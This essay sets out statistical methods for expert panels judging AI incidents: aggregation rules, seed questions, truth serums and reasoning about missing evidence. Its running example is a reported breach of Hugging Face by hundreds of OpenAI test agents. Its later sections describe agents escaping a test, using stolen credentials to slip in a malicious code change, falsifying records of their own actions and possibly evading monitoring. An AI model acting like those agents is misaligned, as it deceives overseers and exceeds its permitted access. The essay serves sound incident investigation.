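Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used past results to learn how much weight to give each AI forecasting model. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping comparisons and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest one. They found such a pair in 11 comparisons, and in all 16 they found a pair within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. Adding more models did not consistently help. Each comparison drew on more than 1,000 shared questions, so the method is of little use to a panel convened for one incident unless the organiser can test its members on seed questions.

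### When one number hides a split

Combining rules work best when members differ by degree. The table shows three ten-member panels whose mean is 50%.

| Members' estimates | Mean | Median | Log-odds average | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | All at 50% |
| Five at 5%, five at 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Nine at 45%, one at 95% | 50% | 45% | 53% | All at 45% |

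No rule for combining judgements distinguishes the first panel from the second. Extremising doesn't help because it multiplies the log odds, which are zero at 50%. But the two panels need different responses. The first may lack evidence, so the investigators should look for more. The second panel's members all think the evidence is nearly conclusive but disagree about which way it points, so the organiser should find out which document or assumption divides them.

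The median is especially fragile when a panel has two camps. If six of eleven members say 95% and five say 5%, the median is 95%. If one of the six switches to 5%, the median falls to 5%, while the mean moves only from 54% to 46%.

In the third panel, the middle half of the estimates leaves out the dissenter's. She may be wrong, or she may be the only member who understood a crucial log. Powell and colleagues found that small groups who disagreed with a crowd were often worth hearing. When they adjusted their extremised average towards such minorities, its Brier score fell from 0.061 to 0.046 on world events and from 0.107 to 0.098 on general knowledge. They suspect that the decisive information is often "lumpy", meaning that only a few people have it, but their data can't confirm this. They recommend the adjustment only with at least 30 past questions and 30 forecasts on each. A small panel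 can't use the formula, but it can publish the minority's view and evidence.

Members can also agree on a claim as a whole while disagreeing about its parts. This could happen with the branch of California's law that requires both deception and increased catastrophic risk. Suppose one member gives 90% to deception and 10% to increased risk if there was deception, while another gives 10% and 90%. Each thinks there is a 9% chance that both conditions hold. If the organiser averages each part first and then multiplies, the answer is 50% × 50%, or 25%, nearly three times what either member believes. That order can make sense when members are experts on different parts. Otherwise the organiser should multiply each member's figures first and then average the results. In either case, the organiser should say which order the panel used.

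### The UN panel's consensus and its critics

In its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. According to a disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and "no member is expected to endorse every single point".

In July, Tucker and colleagues criticised this as a "smoothed broad consensus". They argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where. They asked the panel to publish how it reaches decisions when members disagree, what level of agreement counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also asked for summaries of its meetings and, on contested points, the competing views and the basis for each.

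Their complaint is strong because the panel's own mandate mentions disagreements. Readers can't tell from the disclaimer whether two members or fifteen doubted a finding, or which findings they doubted. They can't tell whether anyone dissented at all, because the disclaimer only states what members aren't expected to endorse. Such disclaimers are common in reports with many authors, but most of those authors have no formal duty to record their disagreements.

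The panel defends its use of consensus as careful. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said that it deliberately included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). On this view, the report contains only what forty scientists from 37 countries could accept, so a government cannot easily dismiss it as one faction's opinion.

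A common account also helps governments that have to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued, from experience with climate change, that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. The page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents the assessment as a common starting point for the governments that met in Geneva that month. If the panel had published forty separate opinions, each government could have quoted the one it liked.

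These are good reasons to publish what members agree on, but they don't justify leaving out the rest. Readers may also give the agreement too much weight. Forty experts who have read the same studies do not provide forty separate pieces of evidence, just as two people who watched the same coin flip do not provide two.

A cautious panel could also leave out a serious risk that a third of its members consider likely. Whether it does depends largely on how many members must accept a sentence for the panel to include it. If each of forty members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a given sentence, all forty would accept it only 13% of the time. A panel of that size therefore has to require less than unanimity, and readers need to know what share of the members had to agree.

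The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise before the panel existed. A separate advisory council would review the experts' report and add dissenting opinions in footnotes. The council would aim for consensus and hold a two-thirds vote if that failed. It could also change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. An incident panel could benefit from similar footnotes if its own members wrote them, but it should not let an outside body rewrite its findings.

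Footnotes can exaggerate dissent if one dissenter among forty gets as much space as everyone else. The organiser can prevent this by stating how many members hold each view and asking dissenters for a probability, their main evidence and what would change their minds. If the panel has distinct camps, it can publish an estimate for each one. It should define the camps by their reasons, such as different standards of care, because a gap between members' estimates on a small panel may be due to chance.

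A panel on the Hugging Face breach could then issue a consensus statement on what the agents did and publish each member's estimates on the disputed questions without names. For the claim about who had read the report, it might list the five members' estimates (60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%), give their log-odds average of 76%, and explain that the organiser did not extremise the average because all five had worked from the same record. It could add that the member who gave 60% doubted whether the person who read the report had the authority to stop the test.

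## Checking a panel when nobody knows the right answer

From five members' published estimates, averaging 76%, readers can learn what a panel thinks, but not how far to trust it. If no log or witness ever settles who at OpenAI had read the report, nobody can compute a Brier score for that claim. An organiser can still test the members on other questions, score their answers against one another, or ask them to forecast events that will settle part of the dispute.

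### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known test in the 1980s. Panel members answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field that the organiser can already answer or soon will be able to. Cooke's method, the classical model, uses the results to decide how much weight each member's answers to the real questions get when they are combined.

For each seed, a member gives three figures: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she judges her uncertainty well, the true answers to many seeds will fall into the bins in roughly those proportions. With *N* seeds, stated probabilities *p*ₖ and observed shares *s*ₖ, the mismatch is

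*D* = 2*N* × sum of *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated member would get a *D* at least this large by chance. The organiser looks it up in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). Suppose Ann and Ben each answer ten seeds. For Ann, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, so she scores 0.83. For Ben, they contain 2, 3, 3 and 2, which means his 90% ranges missed the true answer four times in ten, and he scores 0.10.

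The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. For each seed, the organiser takes the span covering the truth and everyone's figures, adds 10% at each end, and works out the share *r*ₖ of the span that each bin occupies:

information = sum of *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), averaged over the seeds

If the span is 0 to 100 hours and Ann answers 20, 40 and 70, her information score is 0.39. Ben answers 30, 40 and 55 and gets 0.97.

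A member's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If those information scores are typical, Ann gets 77% of the weight and Ben 23%, because his narrower ranges don't make up for how often they miss the truth.

Members whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organiser tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions. This can exclude most of the panel. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and in 12 of them one version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert. An organiser who had recruited engineers, lawyers and sceptics for their variety would then lose that variety.

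### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Early tests strongly favoured Cooke's performance weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests scored the weights on the same seeds used to set them. A fair test holds some seeds back for scoring. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen did this by leaving out one seed at a time, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 studies, but not in a later analysis of 40.

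Cooke objects that leaving out one seed at a time is biased. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, so they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The tester then scores that forecast on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who did worse on the omitted toss.

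Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, using every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

These are convincing majorities, but the tests measured success by Cooke's own score, the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights won by producing narrower ranges, which is a doubtful advantage for an incident panel whose main danger is overconfidence. However, when Eggstaff and colleagues tried all possible splits of 62 studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted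 one 74% of the time.

Experts seem to differ in skill and not only in luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck alone explained the differences, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the members' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, and chance would produce only two or three such panels. About three-quarters of the 530 experts were so poorly calibrated that they would fail a conventional statistical test.

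It is much harder to tell from a few seed questions which experts are good. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all of the weight with some groups and none with others. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) summarises a criticism by Bolger and Rowe, who argued that ten seed questions cannot show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. Those data support the method on average, but an organiser with one panel still can't know whether that panel's weights are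 right.

Seeds on related subjects make this worse. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three social science studies gave only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In one of these studies, experts answered questions about political violence in eight regions, so an unexpected worldwide surge would have made every expert wrong on many seeds at once. All 15 experts who answered every seed had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the method gave 98% of the weight to one of them.

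An incident panel should therefore start from equal weights. Seed questions are still worth including, because members can learn from them that their ranges are too narrow before they answer the real questions.

### Seed questions for AI incidents

The classical model works best with quantities, but many incident questions have yes-or-no answers. For these, the organiser has to sort a member's probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the probabilities in each bin with how often those claims proved true. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) quotes a rule of thumb that every bin should contain at least four expected yeses and four expected noes. The 0–10% bin alone would then need 80 questions, and all ten bins would need 288. Hanea and Nane devised a score for smaller samples, but with fewer than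 25 questions the results were often hard to interpret. For example, one participant's 13 answers scored 0.94 on Cooke's measure and 0.21 on Hanea and Nane's.

The organiser could use the Brier score on the seeds instead. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, object that it can reward bad calibration. They imagine two forecasters who each spread 1,000 rain forecasts evenly between 5% and 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, rain follows 1% of the forecasts below 50% and 99% of those above it. The second gets a much better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17. Nane and Cooke count this as a fault in the score, but an organiser who has the second forecaster's full record should prefer her, because it shows that when she says 45%, the chance of rain is 1%.

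A practical set of seed questions would come from closed cases and mostly have numerical answers. The organiser gives members only the record from early in an old investigation and asks for facts that the investigators established later. Members might estimate how many hours passed between the first alert and the shutdown, or how many accounts the attacker controlled by then. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used a similar approach, scoring experts on past price changes before combining their forecasts of future ones.

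The Hugging Face breach shows how informative such a question can be. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people believed that one or two agents were involved until METR counted about 700. A reviewer whose 90% range in July ran from one to fifty would have had reason to doubt her confidence. But AI specialists now know the answer, so organisers need obscure cases with the names removed, and should ask members afterwards whether they recognised any. Companies' internal reports on service failures would be a good source if the companies also released the early records.

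Each seed should come from a different incident where possible. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of seeds is worth fewer than 15 independent ones.

Closed cases are a biased sample, because investigators close the cases where the evidence is good. A member who does well on these cases can probably read a log, but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether training caused an agent's behaviour.

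### The Bayesian truth serum

Another approach needs no known answers at all. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which each member answers a question and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. Let *x*ₖ be the share who actually give answer *k*, and *y*ₖ the geometric mean of the members' predictions of that share. A member who answers *k* and predicts shares *z*ⱼ receives

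score = ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + sum over all answers *j* of *x*ⱼ ln(*z*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ)

The first term is positive if her answer is more common than the panel predicted. The second is zero if her prediction is perfect and negative otherwise, and the organiser can adjust its weight.

Suppose the question is whether OpenAI's staff had read a warning, and that before anyone sees the record the chance is 50%. If they had read it, 90% of reviewers will conclude so. If they had not, misleading traces in the record will still persuade 60%. Everyone knows these figures. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who concludes "yes" puts the chance at 60% and expects 78% of the panel to answer yes. One who concludes "no" puts it at 20% and expects 66%. If everyone else is honest, the first term of the score gives each of them these expectations:

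| Member's real conclusion | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Honesty is an equilibrium because each panel member does better by telling the truth when the others do. This works because a member's own conclusion is evidence about what others will conclude, so she expects her answer to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts.

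The proof assumes that the panel is large, that members start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, and that they care about their scores. On a panel of five, one member's answer changes the share answering "yes" by 20 percentage points. Sceptics and people who fear loss of control don't start from the same beliefs. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium, because the scores would be identical if everyone swapped "yes" and "no".

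### The surprisingly popular answer

In the example, most reviewers answer yes whether or not the staff had read the warning, so the majority answer cannot show which is true. The panel can tell by comparing the share who answer yes with the share that reviewers predicted, on average. If the staff had read the warning, 90% answer yes, more than the 77% predicted. If they had not, 60% answer yes, less than the 73% predicted.

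The *surprisingly popular* rule picks whichever answer is more common than members predicted. If 60% of members answer "yes" but members predicted on average that 75% would, then "no" has 40% support, more than the predicted 25%, and the rule picks "no" even though the majority answered "yes".

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) with questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people get it wrong. Across tests that included skin diagnoses and art prices, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The advantage seems smaller for future events. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tried the rule on American sports and elections and found that, with people who had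 demonstrated expertise, it did only slightly better than other methods.

The rule depends on a minority who know the truth and also know that others will miss it. On an incident panel, an engineer who notices that two logs use different time zones could be in that minority. But no score that uses only the members' answers can expose a mistake they all share. Suppose OpenAI's data lacked the one message showing that a manager had read the warning. If 90% of the panel answer "no" when asked whether a manager read it, and members had predicted that 80% would, the rule selects the wrong answer and the truth serum rewards those who gave it.

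In a small panel, predictions can miss by chance. With 20 members, the gap between a predicted 75% and an actual 60% is three people. Organisers also have to collect the predictions before any discussion, because members who have heard each other's views no longer need to predict them.

### Scoring members by their peers

Peer prediction, which is closely related to the truth serum, scores a member by how well her answer predicts her colleagues' answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used such scores to decide whose forecasts to give more weight. This improved accuracy across 14 sets of human forecasts without using anyone's past record. Agreement with peers must therefore carry some information about skill, at least when the crowd is mostly right.

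In a simpler version called reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and score each person by how close their forecast is to another group's. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews an experiment with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. People scored this way were almost as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. They were clearly more accurate than people who received no score. Lehmann cautions that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a fixed stand-in for the truth than to having two groups score each other.

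On an incident panel, both groups could score well by repeating METR's report, while a member who found a decisive log entry that everyone else had missed would lose points for using it. Reciprocal scoring is therefore a poor way to choose whose judgement to trust, though it is reasonable for encouraging effort.

### Forecasts that later reports can settle

An organiser can also pair a question that may never be resolved with a related forecast that will resolve by a set date. For example, members could answer both "Had anyone with authority to stop the test read the report by 8 July?" and "Will a public court document or official report say that someone had by the end of 2028?"

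Suppose a member gives the claim itself 70%. She thinks that, if it is true, there is a 60% chance of such a document appearing, and that if it is false there is a 5% chance of a document wrongly confirming it. Her forecast should be

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.435, or about 44%

If the document appears, her belief in the claim should rise to 97%. If the deadline passes without it, her belief should fall only to 50%, because documents often stay private and its absence is therefore weak evidence. Asking for all three numbers in advance commits her to these revisions. It also helps show whether a bad forecast came from misjudging OpenAI's staff or how much the courts would publish.

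The organiser has to check that the later source will address the question. METR's report could resolve a forecast about the number of agents but not one about missed warnings, which its scope excluded. A court ruling might address the warnings, but the case may settle first. The source should also have its own evidence, unlike METR's report, which relied on OpenAI's data.

### How many judgements it takes

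Even linked forecasts that resolve will be too few to establish a single panel's calibration. If a panel gives 80% to *n* unrelated claims and is perfectly calibrated, the share that prove true has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/*n*)

With 20 claims, this is about 9 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the range in which the share would fall about 19 times in 20.

| Claims given 80% | Standard error | Share that prove true |
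|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 62% to 98% |
| 64 | 5 points | 70% to 90% |
| 256 | 2.5 points | 75% to 85% |

An overconfident panel could easily go undetected. Suppose a panel gives 80% probability to each of a set of claims, but only 65% of such claims are true in the long run. If the organiser checks 20 of them and calls the panel overconfident when 12 or fewer prove true, the organiser will detect the overconfidence only 40% of the time.

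Real panels use many different probabilities, which leaves even fewer claims at each level. The forum post *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes a way to pool claims across levels by comparing a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score she should expect if her probabilities are right. For a claim given probability *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*). Twenty claims at 80% have an expected score of 0.16, with a standard error of 0.05. If 14 prove true, the actual score is 0.22, which is no real evidence of overconfidence. The method can't assess a member who always says 50%, because she scores 0.25 whatever happens.

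If five members answer the same 20 questions, the panel has 100 answers but only 20 outcomes to check them against. Outcomes within one incident are also related, since one unexpected discovery can settle several claims at once. If their correlation is 0.2, then by the earlier formula for correlated errors, 20 claims provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the standard error grows to 20 points.

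A standing panel could get a more precise check by spreading its questions over many incidents. If claims about the same incident have the same correlation as before and claims about different incidents have none, the standard error is 18 points with 60 resolved claims about one incident and 7 points with five resolved claims about each of twelve incidents.

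## Judging from an incomplete record

Seed questions and peer scores test how well members judge the evidence they have, but after an AI incident, important evidence may be missing, and members may not know how much. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is a useful case because the investigators recorded how their understanding changed as OpenAI gave them more data.

### What each visit added

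METR began its first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. The team asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and the board's full 1.2 million entries, though the entries arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI had found these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet addresses. That helps find attackers but is a poor way to learn what a typical agent did. A random sample of 285 from the 1,200 agents on the board would have shown, to within about six percentage points, what share joined the attack. Even a much larger sample would overstate that share if it were chosen for signs of intrusion.

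On the second visit, the team measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it held. OpenAI searched harder and traced six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. Any panel with two records of the same events can run this test, using each record to find gaps in the other.

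For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that a simple search linked to the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team could now trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to an agent.

The team learned from the fuller record that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage in one of the agents' projects, as it had assumed. The name usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. After its second visit, the team was still misreading the name of this agent, one of the main coordinators, and was very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

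The team also didn't learn until its third visit that agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions. Its first search for deception had covered between 10 and 30 transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts in the final set contained falsified records, so a random sample of 20 would contain none about 23% of the time. A panel that reported after the first visit could have described its evidence accurately and still been wrong about the incident.

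The team had the transcripts, but an AI model did most of the reading, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

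Transcripts lost material when the agents' working environments reset, and the team estimated that it ended up with a little over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained permissions that might have let them edit it. METR thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

Developers can miss evidence in their own files too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

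Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but four cases make a small test. A scan that catches only 80% of such cases would still catch all four about 41% of the time. An organiser who relies on a developer's search could ask the developer to plant a few dozen invented incidents in the files before searching, and report how many the search finds.

### Knowing that the evidence is one-sided

Panel members may fail to allow for missing evidence even when they know that a record is partial. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, found that people are bad at making this allowance. All participants read the background facts of legal disputes. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's and some both, before predicting how a jury had voted.

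The people who read only one side knew they were missing the other and could have worked out much of its argument, but their predictions still leaned towards the side they had read. They were also less accurate and more confident than the people who had read both sides. Asking them to consider the strength of the opposing case reduced this skew but did not remove it.

A panel that reads only one side's account will usually find fewer contradictions than a panel that reads both, which probably makes the account easier to believe. A panel's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether its record is complete. Members who had read only OpenAI's account of agents searching for solutions might feel surer of the agents' motive than members who had also read METR's account of agents trying to fool the scorer.

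An organiser can measure this effect on the panel. Half the members read OpenAI's report first and the other half read METR's, and everyone gives an estimate after each report. If the second report moves the typical estimate by 25 points, a third account, perhaps from the staff who were on call, could plausibly move it a long way too. The panel should then publish a wider range than its members' current agreement suggests.

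### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Reviewers also know how an incident ended, which the people involved did not know at the time. Fischhoff (1975) studied the effect of this knowledge in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*. He had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Groups told that a different outcome had occurred also rated that outcome as more likely.

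In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who did not know it did. It is therefore probably not enough to tell a panel to ignore what happened after 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's test.

The severity of harm can change how reviewers judge the conduct that led to it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent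 injury was changed to a temporary one.

These two biases could push a panel on the Hugging Face breach in opposite directions. The June alert looks like an obvious warning once reviewers know that the agents escaped, but the decision to continue looks more reasonable when they also know that the agents did little lasting damage. If the same agents had deleted thousands of Hugging Face's models, many reviewers would probably judge that decision more harshly, even though the staff would have known the same things when they made it.

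Reviewers don't have to ignore the outcome completely. Suppose agents escape from 1% of careful tests and 10% of careless ones, and a reviewer who knows nothing about the precautions gives a 20% chance that this test was careless. After learning that agents escaped, she should raise that to

(0.20 × 0.10)/(0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 71%

If a reviewer already has a full record of the precautions, she learns much less about them from the escape. She learns even less from the damage afterwards, because much of it depended on what the agents happened to find. An outcome therefore deserves more weight when the record of the conduct is thin.

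Incident records are also incomplete because they contain the alerts that came before the disaster but usually leave out similar alerts that came to nothing. Ignoring an alert would look careless if it was the only one of its kind that OpenAI's staff had seen all summer, but ordinary if they had seen two hundred and all the others were harmless. A panel needs the other alerts before it can say how clear the warning was.

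The best protection is to show members the record in stages. They first see what the staff could see on 27 June, mixed with other alerts from the same weeks, and write down what they would have done before they see what followed. This won't work well for a breach every specialist has read about, unless the organiser changes the names and details enough to disguise it. For a disguised case, the organiser can also use Caplan and colleagues' method, giving half the members a harmless ending and half a disastrous one. The difference between the two groups shows how much the ending affects their judgements.

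### Weighting what the missing evidence might show

Since people make too little allowance for missing evidence on their own, an organiser can have them make the allowance explicitly. Each member lists what the missing material could show, judges the claim under each possibility, and weights the possibilities by how likely they are:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the claim if the missing material shows possibility *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the chance that it does. The possibilities must not overlap, and the weights *w*ᵢ must add up to 100%.

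Suppose a panel is judging whether, by 8 July, someone with authority to stop OpenAI's test had read a report that agents had reached the internet. The panel has OpenAI's published chronology but not the messages staff exchanged at the time. The table shows three possibilities and the weight each of three panel members gives them. The members agree on what each possibility would mean but not on how likely it is.

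| What the messages might show | Chance the claim is true in that case | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Cara's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager replied to such a report | 98% | 45% | 25% | 65% |
| Staff sent a manager the report, but nobody replied | 60% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| No sign that the report went beyond the staff on call | 15% | 25% | 45% | 10% |
| **Probability of the claim** | | **66%** | **49%** | **80%** |

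Ann's figure comes from 0.45 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.15. The calculation adds no evidence, but it can expose an inconsistency. If Ann had answered 80% before making the list, she would have to change either that answer or one of the numbers in her column. She should also consider why the messages are missing, because a company's refusal to release them may call for different weights than a lost log would.

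Averaging the three results would give 65% and hide what the members disagree about. The panel would do better to publish a range of 49% to 80%, say that the answer depends mainly on how likely a manager's reply is, and print the table so that readers can try their own weights. If nobody can defend any set of weights, the range to publish is the full span of the second column, 15% to 98%. Both ranges show how the answer changes with an assumption and are not confidence intervals.

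The same numbers tell the panel which evidence to ask for first. Ann's expected Brier penalty is now 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. If she could read the messages, she would end up at 98%, 60% or 15%, and her expected penalty would be

0.45 × (0.98 × 0.02) + 0.30 × (0.60 × 0.40) + 0.25 × (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.11

Obtaining the messages would therefore halve her expected penalty. If reading more agent transcripts would move her estimate only to 70% or 62%, with equal chances, it would lower the expected penalty by less than 0.002. For this claim, a day spent obtaining the messages would therefore reduce the penalty far more than a day spent reading transcripts.

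For questions that ask for a share or a count, the panel can work out the lowest and highest possible values without any weights. Suppose members have 30% of the agents' messages, and a fifth of those discuss how to tamper with records. The overall share is 6% if none of the unseen messages do, and 76% if all of them do. If members had 90% of the messages and found the same proportion, the range would be 18% to 28%. Nobody expects the extremes to be true, but they show how much a confident estimate depends on assuming that the unseen messages resemble the seen ones. That assumption was doubtful for transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for intrusion.

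### Evidence that reviewers see and readers don't

Investigators sometimes see evidence they can't publish, so readers have an even less complete record than the investigators do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one.

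The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because its safeguards or training were good. The withheld examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the same answer for a worse reason, such as trusting the monitoring. The reason matters for forecasting because limited capability would no longer provide protection once models improved, and safety would then depend more on the monitoring that the reviewers doubted.

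The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not check what Anthropic had left out of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

METR had far more access for two documents it published in November on the risk that AI will speed up AI research dangerously. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Two panels that had seen different data could easily agree that the risk was low but disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

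Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's wider findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A panel using the assessment therefore knows roughly what evidence is missing and can apply the weighting method to those gaps.

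An earlier review at OpenAI had worse terms. The news outlet CNA reported in October that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal systems between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions, whereas in the Hugging Face inquiry they were free to indicate important ones.

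That restriction affects what a reader can infer when a report mentions no redactions. Suppose developers remove something important from 30% of such reports. If reviewers can and always do disclose this, a report that mentions no redactions has had nothing important removed. If they can't, a reader who has read every page still faces a 30% chance that something important is missing. A panel should therefore ask about the terms of a review before deciding how much to rely on it. METR and Redwood expected future reviews of this kind to be more transparent.

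OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A panel can reasonably treat the weaknesses as established and estimate the probability that they were fixed.

### Keeping the evidence

No method of weighting is as good as having the evidence, and some evidence disappears quickly. In its September brief, GovAI recommended that the law specify what data frontier AI developers must preserve, and called for more reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action. Both measures would have helped with the Hugging Face breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

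The brief's other recommendations would change which records exist and who examines them. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, and a trial of "safe harbor" protection for developers who report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they had fixed them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

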